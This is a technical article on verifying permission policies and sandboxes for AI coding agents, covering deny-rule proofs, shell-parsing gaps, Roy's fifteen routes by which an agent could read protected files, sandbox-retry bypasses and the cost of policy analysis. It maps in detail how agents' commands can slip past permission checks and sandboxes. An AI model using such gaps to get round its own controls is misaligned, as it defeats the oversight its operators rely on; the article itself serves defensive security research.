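A solver can prove that a deny-first policy blocks every command starting with `git push `. That is a fact about text, whereas the policy's author wants to keep code off a server. Three claims together would establish that:

1. The policy denies every call of a given form.
2. Every call that can have the unwanted effect has that form.
3. The effect cannot happen without a call that the program checks.

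Let F be the set of calls of the given form, here the shell commands that start with `git push `. Let E be the set of calls that can publish code in some state of the computer. The first claim is that P(c) = deny for every c in F, and the second is that E ⊆ F. Together they imply that the policy denies every call in E. Adding the third claim implies that the agent cannot publish code.

Formal policy analysis proves only the first claim. E does not appear in the solver's formula, so the solver cannot detect a command that publishes code but is outside F.

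### Why a command's text does not settle its effect

Before running a command, a shell replaces variables with their values and works out where one command ends and the next begins. The permission checker interprets the command earlier, and its interpretation can differ from the shell's. Each program then interprets its arguments in its own way, and some programs run further code. For example, a test runner executes the project's tests, which the agent may have just written. A command's effect also depends on the computer's settings, which determine which program a name refers to and which server receives a push. No checker can predict the effects of every command in general, because it is undecidable whether an arbitrary program will ever perform a given action.

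Vendors acknowledge that permission rules don't fully limit what an agent can do. According to Anthropic, a deny or ask rule for the shell covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". OpenCode's *Security* describes the permission system as a way to keep users aware of the agent's actions, "not designed to provide security isolation". Claude Code asks before its file tools act outside the working folder, but Anthropic warns that a shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can.

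### How far better parsing helps

Claude Code and Codex split simple chains of commands before matching them. Claude Code also applies deny and ask rules to commands nested inside other commands, and it removes wrappers on a fixed list, such as a program that only sets a time limit. In Manual mode, it asks the user about any command it cannot fully analyse. Codex splits only chains of plain words. It treats a more complicated script as a single call to the shell, so an allow rule for one command in the script cannot approve the whole script.

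These steps help identify the commands in a piece of text, but they do not establish what each program will do, and the shell still interprets the text a second time. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested the checkers of eight coding agents against a real shell, and every checker approved some commands whose effects the test policy prohibited.

Li's proposed defence, ShellPlan, removes the second interpretation. It translates a restricted part of the shell language into a structured plan, checks the plan and starts the listed programs directly, without a shell. The checked plan is therefore the plan that runs, which addresses one of the two invariants Joshi left open. ShellPlan also lists acceptable options and arguments for 20 common utilities and refers anything outside those lists to a person. Removing the second interpretation was not enough without these lists, as an earlier prototype that lacked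 them still approved 32 of 55 test commands with prohibited effects.

Li proves two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan:

- ShellPlan starts only the programs in an approved plan and a fixed set of read-only checks, and never passes any of the command's text to a shell.
- If a plan uses only the specified utilities, the theorem limits which other programs can start and which files can change.

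The second theorem assumes that programs and settings outside the project are trustworthy and that the utilities behave as specified. Li tested the assumption about the utilities but did not prove it. The theorem does not cover build tools or test runners. It also does not cover secrecy, because it limits which files a command can write, not which it can read. The theorem could help justify a rule against changing files, but not R4.

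Under read-only policies, ShellPlan approved none of 4,174 test commands with prohibited effects. In a separate test with ten models, agents completed 74 of 100 ordinary tasks with ShellPlan and 93 without it. Smaller models accounted for most of the loss.

### Typed tools

The second claim is much easier to establish for a tool with a few narrow arguments, such as `git_push` from the Cedar example. If its code builds the push from its arguments alone, every `git_push` call that publishes to `main` must name `main` as the branch. A rule about the branch then covers all of those calls, and a reviewer can confirm this by reading one short function.

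The arguments to a push still do not determine its destination, because the remote `origin` is a name for an address in the repository's settings. An agent that can edit those settings can change the address. The tool could prevent this by accepting only addresses from a fixed list.

File paths have a similar weakness because a path can be a link to another file. Claude Code applies a deny rule if either the requested path or the file it leads to matches, but it applies an allow rule only if both match. When a tool opens the file, it checks that the path still leads to the approved location.

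As noted for Cedar, typed tools can lose their advantage if the agent also has a general shell. A shell or code interpreter takes a whole program as its argument, and the second claim has to hold for all the agent's tools together.

### Can another tool reach the same file?

R4 denies the file-reading tool access to `secrets/*`, and a solver can prove that this tool never opens a file in the folder. But the shell tool has its own rules, and one of them, R1, allows git, which also reads files. Progent checks one tool at a time and cannot detect this overlap, because its formulas don't encode that two tools can reach the same file.

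According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies a rule like R4 to its file-reading tool, to common shell commands it recognises as file commands, and to files that a command reads through input redirection. The rule does not cover programs that open files themselves.

Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, examines this problem in a working project. Roy uses Claude Code on a physics simulation that contains unpublished models. The compiler has to read the files that hold these models, but their contents must not reach the agent, whose transcript leaves the machine. Roy identified fifteen routes by which the agent could obtain the contents and compared them with the project's permission rules and sandbox:

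| Protection | Routes |
|---|---|
| permission rules and sandbox | 2 |
| sandbox only | 7 |
| permission rules only | 1 |
| neither | 5 |

The permission rules covered three of the fifteen routes. The agent also ran in a container, an isolated environment that can reach only the folders the user gives it, but the container covered none of the routes because the protected files were inside the project folder. On the five open routes, the agent gets the file through a program that the rules already permit, such as the compiler.

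The counts describe one configuration, and each route stands for a class of methods, so the counts do not measure how often an attack would succeed. Roy saw the agent's requests refused on two routes and classified the others from documentation and how shells work. No second person checked the results.

Other products have similar gaps. Roy quotes GitHub as saying that Copilot's command-line and agent modes do not support the setting for excluding files. Cursor says that its ignore file cannot stop the agent's terminal or external tool servers from reading the listed files.

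### What a sandbox adds

An operating-system sandbox checks an operation, such as opening a file, when a program attempts it. The spelling of the command no longer matters, and neither does the number of programs between the command and the file. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) expresses such a guarantee as a set of conditions. The paper's specification covers a process and all its descendants, together called Q here:

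- writes(Q) ⊆ W
- reads(Q) ⊆ W ∪ R
- net(Q) = ∅

W is the working folder, R is the set of read-only locations, and the last line means Q has no network access. R4 would need one more condition, reads(Q) ∩ S = ∅, where S is the secrets folder. For shell commands, these conditions replace the second and third claims, because the sandbox checks each effect without having to infer it from a command.

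The sandbox has to control the operations themselves. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a prototype that used environment variables to send network traffic to a dead address. This stopped many ordinary tools from reaching the network, but the limit was only "advisory" because a program could ignore the variables and open its own connection. OpenAI's later version runs commands under a separate Windows account and uses firewall rules to block that account's outgoing traffic.

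The third claim also depends on what runs inside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex applies its sandbox boundary to built-in file operations and the commands it starts. In Claude Code, the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands and the processes they start. File tools, hooks and local tool servers run outside it, according to Anthropic. In Claude Code, R4 therefore needs the permission rule to cover the file-reading tool and the sandbox to cover shell commands. For unattended work, Anthropic considers the shell sandbox not enough by itself and suggests also running it inside a container or virtual machine.

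### Building the sandbox from the same rules

Claude Code combines the file paths and network domains in its permission rules with the sandbox's own settings. An author can therefore write R4 once and have both layers enforce it. The other example rules are harder to translate:

| Rule | Nearest sandbox setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| R1, allow git | none | a sandbox limits files and connections, not command names |
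| R2, deny pushes | block the git server | also blocks downloads from it |
| R3, allow the push to `docs` | permit the git server | also permits the push to `main` |
| R4, deny reading secrets | deny access to the folder | covers every sandboxed program |
| R5, allow reading files | permit reads elsewhere | applies to every sandboxed program |

R2 and R3 cannot both hold at this level because pushes to `main` and `docs` go to the same server. Claude Code's network proxy checks the server's name and by default does not inspect encrypted traffic, so it cannot detect which branch a push targets. The server receives the branch name and can treat the two branches differently. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, for example, GitHub applies the repository's branch protection rules to the agent's pushes, unless the connected account is allowed to bypass them.

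In a project's permission rules, `/secrets` means a folder in the project, but in the sandbox settings it means a folder at the top of the file system. A deny rule always overrides an allow rule in the permission layer, but when the sandbox's read settings overlap, the one with the narrower path applies. An entry that lets sandboxed commands read `secrets/public` could therefore reopen part of a folder that R4 closes to the file-reading tool. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, updated in August 2026, instead states that allowed read paths override denied ones. Anyone who models the sandbox should test which rule their version follows.

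### What would prove that the layers agree?

Let B be the set of operations that the rules are meant to prohibit, such as reading `secrets/key`, and let O be the set that the sandbox permits. A proof of agreement needs three parts:

1. O ∩ B = ∅, so the sandbox's settings permit nothing prohibited.
2. Every operation by a sandboxed process belongs to O.
3. Every tool outside the sandbox has its own check that refuses the operations in B.

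The first part compares two sets of path patterns or domains, so a solver can handle it. The second part concerns the code that enforces the sandbox. Shi and colleagues make this distinction for Aletheia, which builds sandboxes from a list of permissions. They point out that comparing the sets of permitted operations does not prove that the sandbox enforces them. O can also be larger than the set of operations named in the original rules. In their method, permission to run a script has to include permission to run its interpreter, which may be able to run other scripts.

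Some recent systems reduce the amount of code a proof would have to cover. *ActPlane* (2026) compiles policy rules into checks that run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and apply to all processes the agent starts. A bug in its compiler can weaken only the rules the agent sets for itself, so the higher-level restrictions depend on the kernel's enforcement code and the trusted policy. *Sandlock* (2026) turns the fixed part of a policy into Linux kernel restrictions but leaves decisions that depend on the running program to a separate supervisor, which a proof would have to cover.

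The proof also has to account for commands that run outside the sandbox. If a sandboxed command fails in Claude Code, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox, and a matching allow rule approves the retry without a prompt. Under R1, a git command could run this way without the sandbox's restriction on the secrets folder. Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox by default if the sandbox cannot start. Administrators can turn off both behaviours, and a proof that relies on the sandbox should list those settings among its assumptions.

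A sandbox that enforces its policy perfectly still cannot control what a permitted server does with a request. *Airlock* (2026) aims to check all of an agent's file and network operations against the user's policy, but its guarantees exclude the misuse of authorised remote services.

### Is the limited proof still useful?

Proving the first claim removes configuration errors, and Roy's project shows how these arise. In five weeks, its deny list grew from 14 rules to 586. The last revision added 30 rules but named no new commands. The list had blocked fifteen commands from reading a protected folder but not from reading a separate protected file, and the revision corrected this. A solver could have found all fifteen by searching for commands that the list blocked on one target and allowed on the other.

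Such errors matter because an agent that makes an honest mistake will probably use the ordinary form of a command, which the rules cover. A counterexample is also useful without the other two claims, because if a policy allows `git push origin main`, the agent can publish code unless another layer stops it.

The objection is that people may mistake a proof about commands for a proof about effects. According to the University of Vermont's guide, the most common mistake with Claude Code is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything the agent reads. The guide gives no figures and does not discuss proofs, but it is easy to imagine users misreading a tool's report that "no push can run" in a similar way. Even if a proof showed that Roy's 586 rules work as written, the rules would still not cover twelve of the fifteen routes.

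The analysis is still worth doing, but its result should be worded narrowly. "The policy denies every shell command that starts with `git push `" is accurate and lets a reviewer see what remains to be checked. Claiming that "the agent cannot push" would also require a typed push tool or branch protection on the server, and evidence that the agent has no other way to publish code.

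## How do the size and form of a policy affect the cost of analysis?

Deciding one tool call takes little compute. The program tests each rule's condition on the call and applies the conflict rule, so the work grows in proportion to the number of rules. Yu and colleagues report that NOMOS, which compiles written policies into rules, decides a call in microseconds. At a microsecond per rule, checking 500 rules would take half a millisecond.

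A proof has to cover every possible call. A tool with 40 true-or-false arguments has about a trillion, and a shell tool has an unlimited number. The amount of computation a proof needs therefore depends on how easily an analysis can group calls that the policy treats alike.

Checks on individual calls run while the agent works, and an agent may make hundreds of calls in a session, so delays add up. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) estimates that richer checks, such as tracing where each argument came from, may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds per call. At 100 milliseconds per call, they would add 20 seconds to a session of 200 calls. A team has to repeat a proof only when the policy changes, and can usually wait several seconds before accepting an edit. Progent, however, compares policies while the agent works, so the agent has to wait for the comparison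 too.

### What makes a condition hard

The difficulty of a proof depends on what the rules' conditions can express:

| Conditions | Question | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| prefixes | does one rule's prefix cover another's? | one comparison of two texts |
| combinations of true-or-false facts | do the deny rules together cover an allow rule? | co-NP-complete |
| general regular expressions | does one cover another? | PSPACE-complete |
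| equations between texts, with joining and replace-all | is there a solution? | undecidable |

Each Codex rule is a prefix that matches any command starting with certain words. Two prefixes overlap only if one is the beginning of the other, so `git push` and `git pull` have no command in common. Checking whether several deny rules together cover everything that starts with `git push` is no harder, because one of them must match the bare command `git push`, and any prefix that matches it also matches every command that starts with it.

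Comparing two policies made only of prefixes is also easy. Every command matches the same rules as the longest listed prefix it starts with, so the comparison only has to test each prefix as a command, plus one command that matches no prefix. For R1 to R3 in Codex, the tests are `git`, `git push`, `git push origin docs` and `npm test`. Two policies with 500 different prefixes between them need 501 tests.

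Conditions that combine several facts are harder because, as in the earlier refund example, several deny rules can together cover an allow rule that none of them covers alone. Deciding whether they do is at least as hard as recognising a tautology, a formula that is true for all values of its variables. Take a formula T₁ ∨ T₂ ∨ … ∨ Tₘ, in which each term joins variables or their negations with "and". Deciding whether such a formula is a tautology is a standard co-NP-complete problem. Anyone can turn the formula into a policy:

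1. Give a tool one true-or-false argument for each variable.
2. Write an allow rule that matches every call.
3. For each term, write a deny rule with that term as its condition.

Under deny-overrides, this policy allows a call exactly when every term is false, so it allows nothing exactly when the formula is a tautology. The policy is about as long as the formula, so a fast method for checking coverage would also recognise tautologies quickly. No method can do this in polynomial time for every formula unless P = NP. This limit applies to the worst case, and a solver often finishes without trying every combination.

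Text patterns can be just as hard to analyze. AWS policies have two wildcards, `*` for any text and `?` for any single character. If a three-character text represents three true-or-false values, the pattern `1?0` means the first is true and the third is false. An allow rule for `???` and one deny rule per term then reproduce the construction, with extra deny rules such as `*a*` to exclude characters other than 0 and 1. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for coding agents, that checking exactly whether a deny rule can be deleted without unblocking any call is co-NP-hard once the patterns mix kinds of wildcards.

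With general regular expressions, comparing just two patterns is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only a polynomial amount of memory but is at least as hard as every co-NP problem. A common method turns each expression into a deterministic automaton, which reads a text one character at a time. For example, the eight-character expression `.*1.{19}` matches texts whose twentieth character from the end is 1. Its automaton needs a separate state for each possible arrangement of 1s in the last 20 characters, which makes 2²⁰ states, or about a million.

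Some conditions build new strings, such as one requiring a destination path to equal the source path with every `src` replaced by `build`. A single rule like this may cause no problem for analysis, but if conditions can freely combine string joining and replace-all, no procedure can answer every question about them.

Solvers also fail on decidable problems. In the test by Backes and colleagues, Z3 and CVC4 failed on the two patterns `ab*b*b*b` and `a*b*b*b`, which have only eight and seven characters.

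### Measured times

Published timings are scarce and measure different things. In the table, a dash marks a missing figure.

| System | Year | Task | Policy size | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margrave | 2005 | compare two versions of a policy | 50 variables, 1,133 nodes in the combined diagram | — | 2 milliseconds |
| Zelkova | 2018 | answer one query | — | — | — |
| Cedar's symbolic compiler | 2024 | compare two policies | — | — | — |
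| Progent | 2025 | check whether a revision is a narrowing | — | — | — |
| PolicySummarizer | 2026 | solve and count for one policy | — | 16-core AMD Threadripper Pro, 256 GiB of memory | 5.8 seconds for AWS, 2.4 for Google Cloud, 1.0 for Azure |
| AutoCedar | 2026 | write and check a policy, including model calls | — | — | 8.9 or 24.6 seconds, depending on the model |
| NOMOS | 2026 | check rules for structural faults, without a solver | 10 rules for the airline, 5 for retail | — | milliseconds |

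The PolicySummarizer figures, from Vatsa and colleagues, are averages and include counting the allowed requests, which takes more work than a yes-or-no answer. AutoCedar's are averages over 221 tasks. Vatsa and colleagues do not separate the solver's time from the language model's, but the solver must have taken less than 8.9 seconds per task on average with the faster model. Shi and colleagues report no time for Progent's check, although the agent has to wait for it.

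The best available evidence for Zelkova is how many queries it handles. The range reported for 2018 includes ten million queries a day, or about 116 a second. The newer AWS tool, which analyses several policies together, handled about three a second. Cloud providers can therefore run such analyses routinely, but these rates can't be used to work out how long a query takes, because many machines can share the work.

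### How large agent policies are

Many projects have no permission rules. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) searched 6,145 public configuration files for AI agents and found explicit permissions in 31 of them, or 0.5 percent. Among files that configure automated jobs on GitHub, the figure was 33 percent. The search relied on text patterns, so it may have missed some declarations.

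Most settings files that contain rules have only allow rules. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 public Claude Code settings files and found that about 200 of them, or 1.1 percent, contained a deny rule. A file with only allow rules has no conflicts within itself. However, these were local files, which developers usually keep private, and other settings files on the same machines may have contained deny rules. UpGuard does not report the number of rules per file.

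Individual examples give an idea of the number:

- A social science project's Claude Code settings, printed in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), have 5 allow rules and 11 deny rules.
- The default policy in *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), a system for confining coding agents, has 26 rules for file paths.
- The developer Nadel had a settings file with 41 entries and asked Claude Code to remove redundant and risky ones, which left 15.
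- The deny list in Roy's physics project grew to 586 rules.

Nadel's clean-up is a good use for a solver, which could show which of the 26 deleted entries had made no difference.

The number of tools also varies. Many agents get their tools from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) counted 177,436 tools on 19,388 such servers, an average of nine per server. The benchmark *MCP-Atlas* (2026) connects agents to 36 servers with 220 tools in total. A cloud provider's agent for managing virtual networks has 60 tools, according to *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026).

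The number of rules in a merged policy is the sum of the rules in its settings layers. Anthropic documents five scopes for Claude Code's settings and merges the permission rules from all of them, so five files of 20 rules each make a policy of 100 rules. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), OpenCode also has five layers, from built-in defaults to rules for a single session. In a company with 1,000 developers, each may have a different merged policy, but under deny-overrides the company can prove from the managed file alone that its central prohibitions hold for every developer.

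All of these policies except Roy's are small. Margrave's 50 variables suggest that policies of this size are manageable if their conditions are simple, although 50 variables are not the same as 50 rules. None of the times in the table comes from an agent policy with hundreds of rules.

### How many pairs of rules to check

A policy with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Only the pairs with different effects need a conflict check. The last two columns show how long it would take to check every pair at two assumed speeds:

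| Rules | All pairs | Pairs with different effects, if half allow and half deny | All pairs at 1 microsecond each | All pairs at 10 milliseconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 625 | about 1 millisecond | 12 seconds |
| 500 | 124,750 | 62,500 | about 0.1 seconds | 21 minutes |

Comparing two prefixes might take a microsecond, and a fairly quick solver query might take 10 milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds per pair, checking every pair in a large policy is too slow to do while an agent waits, but acceptable overnight.

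Most questions don't require checking every pair of rules. Finding every rule that never decides a call takes one solver query per rule, so a policy with 500 rules needs 500 queries instead of 124,750, but each query is larger because it contains the other rules. Comparing two versions of a policy takes one query per tool.

### Keeping the analysis practical

Rules for different tools cannot match the same call, so an analysis can treat each tool separately. In the social science project's file, only 9 of the 55 pairs of allow and deny rules name the same tool. If 500 rules are spread evenly over ten tools, 12,250 pairs share a tool, about a tenth of all pairs. AutoCedar goes further and runs a separate query for each combination of user type, action and resource type. Splitting by tool helps least when most of the rules are for the shell.

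Restricting the patterns in a policy can make it easier to analyse. Cedar, as Cutler and colleagues designed it, has no general regular expressions. NOMOS is stricter and only allows conditions from a fixed list (34 conditions for three customer-service domains), so its structural checks only have to compare sets of names. A system can also restrict the commands themselves. *Names Are Not Objects* requires the subcommand to come right after `git`, which excludes `git -C . push` and lets a simple pattern cover more of the ways to push. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) advises teams that rely on an analysis to also specify the analyser and the part of the policy language it accepts.

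Under deny-overrides, a program can accept an added deny rule or a deleted allow rule without running the solver. It can also reuse an earlier result if nothing has changed, but in Claude Code an edit to any of the settings files can make that result out of date.

Running several solvers in parallel can shorten the wait for an answer, because solvers use different search strategies and one may finish quickly where another gets stuck. A system that takes the first answer, as Zelkova does, waits only for the fastest solver, but it uses computing time on all of them.

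In the tests by Vatsa and colleagues, 4.8 percent of the AWS policy comparisons timed out. The right time limit depends on how soon the result is needed. An agent in the middle of a task may be able to wait a second, whereas a nightly check of a company's policies can take hours.

Shi and colleagues do not specify what Progent does when Z3 returns `unknown`. Treating the revision as an expansion would preserve monotonic confinement but lead to more approval prompts. On AgentDojo, 6 percent of revisions were expansions, so if another 4.8 percent ended in `unknown`, about 11 percent would need approval. A tool that only warns about useless rules can skip the warning when the solver returns `unknown`.

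### The number of rules or the form of their conditions

For the agent policies described here, the form of the conditions limits analysis more than the size of the policy does. A policy of 500 prefixes is easy to analyse, but two solvers can fail on just two short patterns. Vatsa and colleagues give a similar example from AWS, in which a policy with two statements produced a regular expression of more than 4,000 characters.

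The number of arguments that a condition can test matters too. Suppose every rule restricts each of d numeric arguments to a range. With n rules, each argument has at most 2n limits, which divide its possible values into at most 2n + 1 intervals. The policy treats all calls in the same combination of intervals alike, so a simple analysis could test one call from each of the (2n + 1)ᵈ combinations:

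| | 50 rules | 500 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 arguments | about 10,000 | about 1 million |
| 5 arguments | about 10 billion | about 10¹⁵ |

With two arguments, ten times as many rules require about 100 times as many tests. Adding three arguments to a policy with 50 rules multiplies the number of tests by about a million. Solvers avoid most of these tests by ruling out many combinations at once, but none of their methods is fast in every case.

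Coding agents' policies are easier to analyze because many of their rules are simple. UpGuard found a rule allowing every `find` command in 29.0 percent of files, every `rm` command in 22.2 percent and every `git push` in 19.7 percent, and all of these rules are plain prefixes.

Size still matters indirectly, because a longer policy is more likely to contain a difficult condition. If one rule in a hundred were too hard for the solver, and such rules occurred independently, the chance of a policy containing at least one would be 39 percent for 50 rules and above 99 percent for 500.

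A single condition that is hard to analyze need not prevent a proof. Under deny-overrides, the analyst can replace it with a simpler condition, as with temporal conditions, that matches more calls in an allow rule or fewer in a deny rule. The simpler condition can cause false alarms, so the program should run any counterexample through the real policy, which takes only microseconds.
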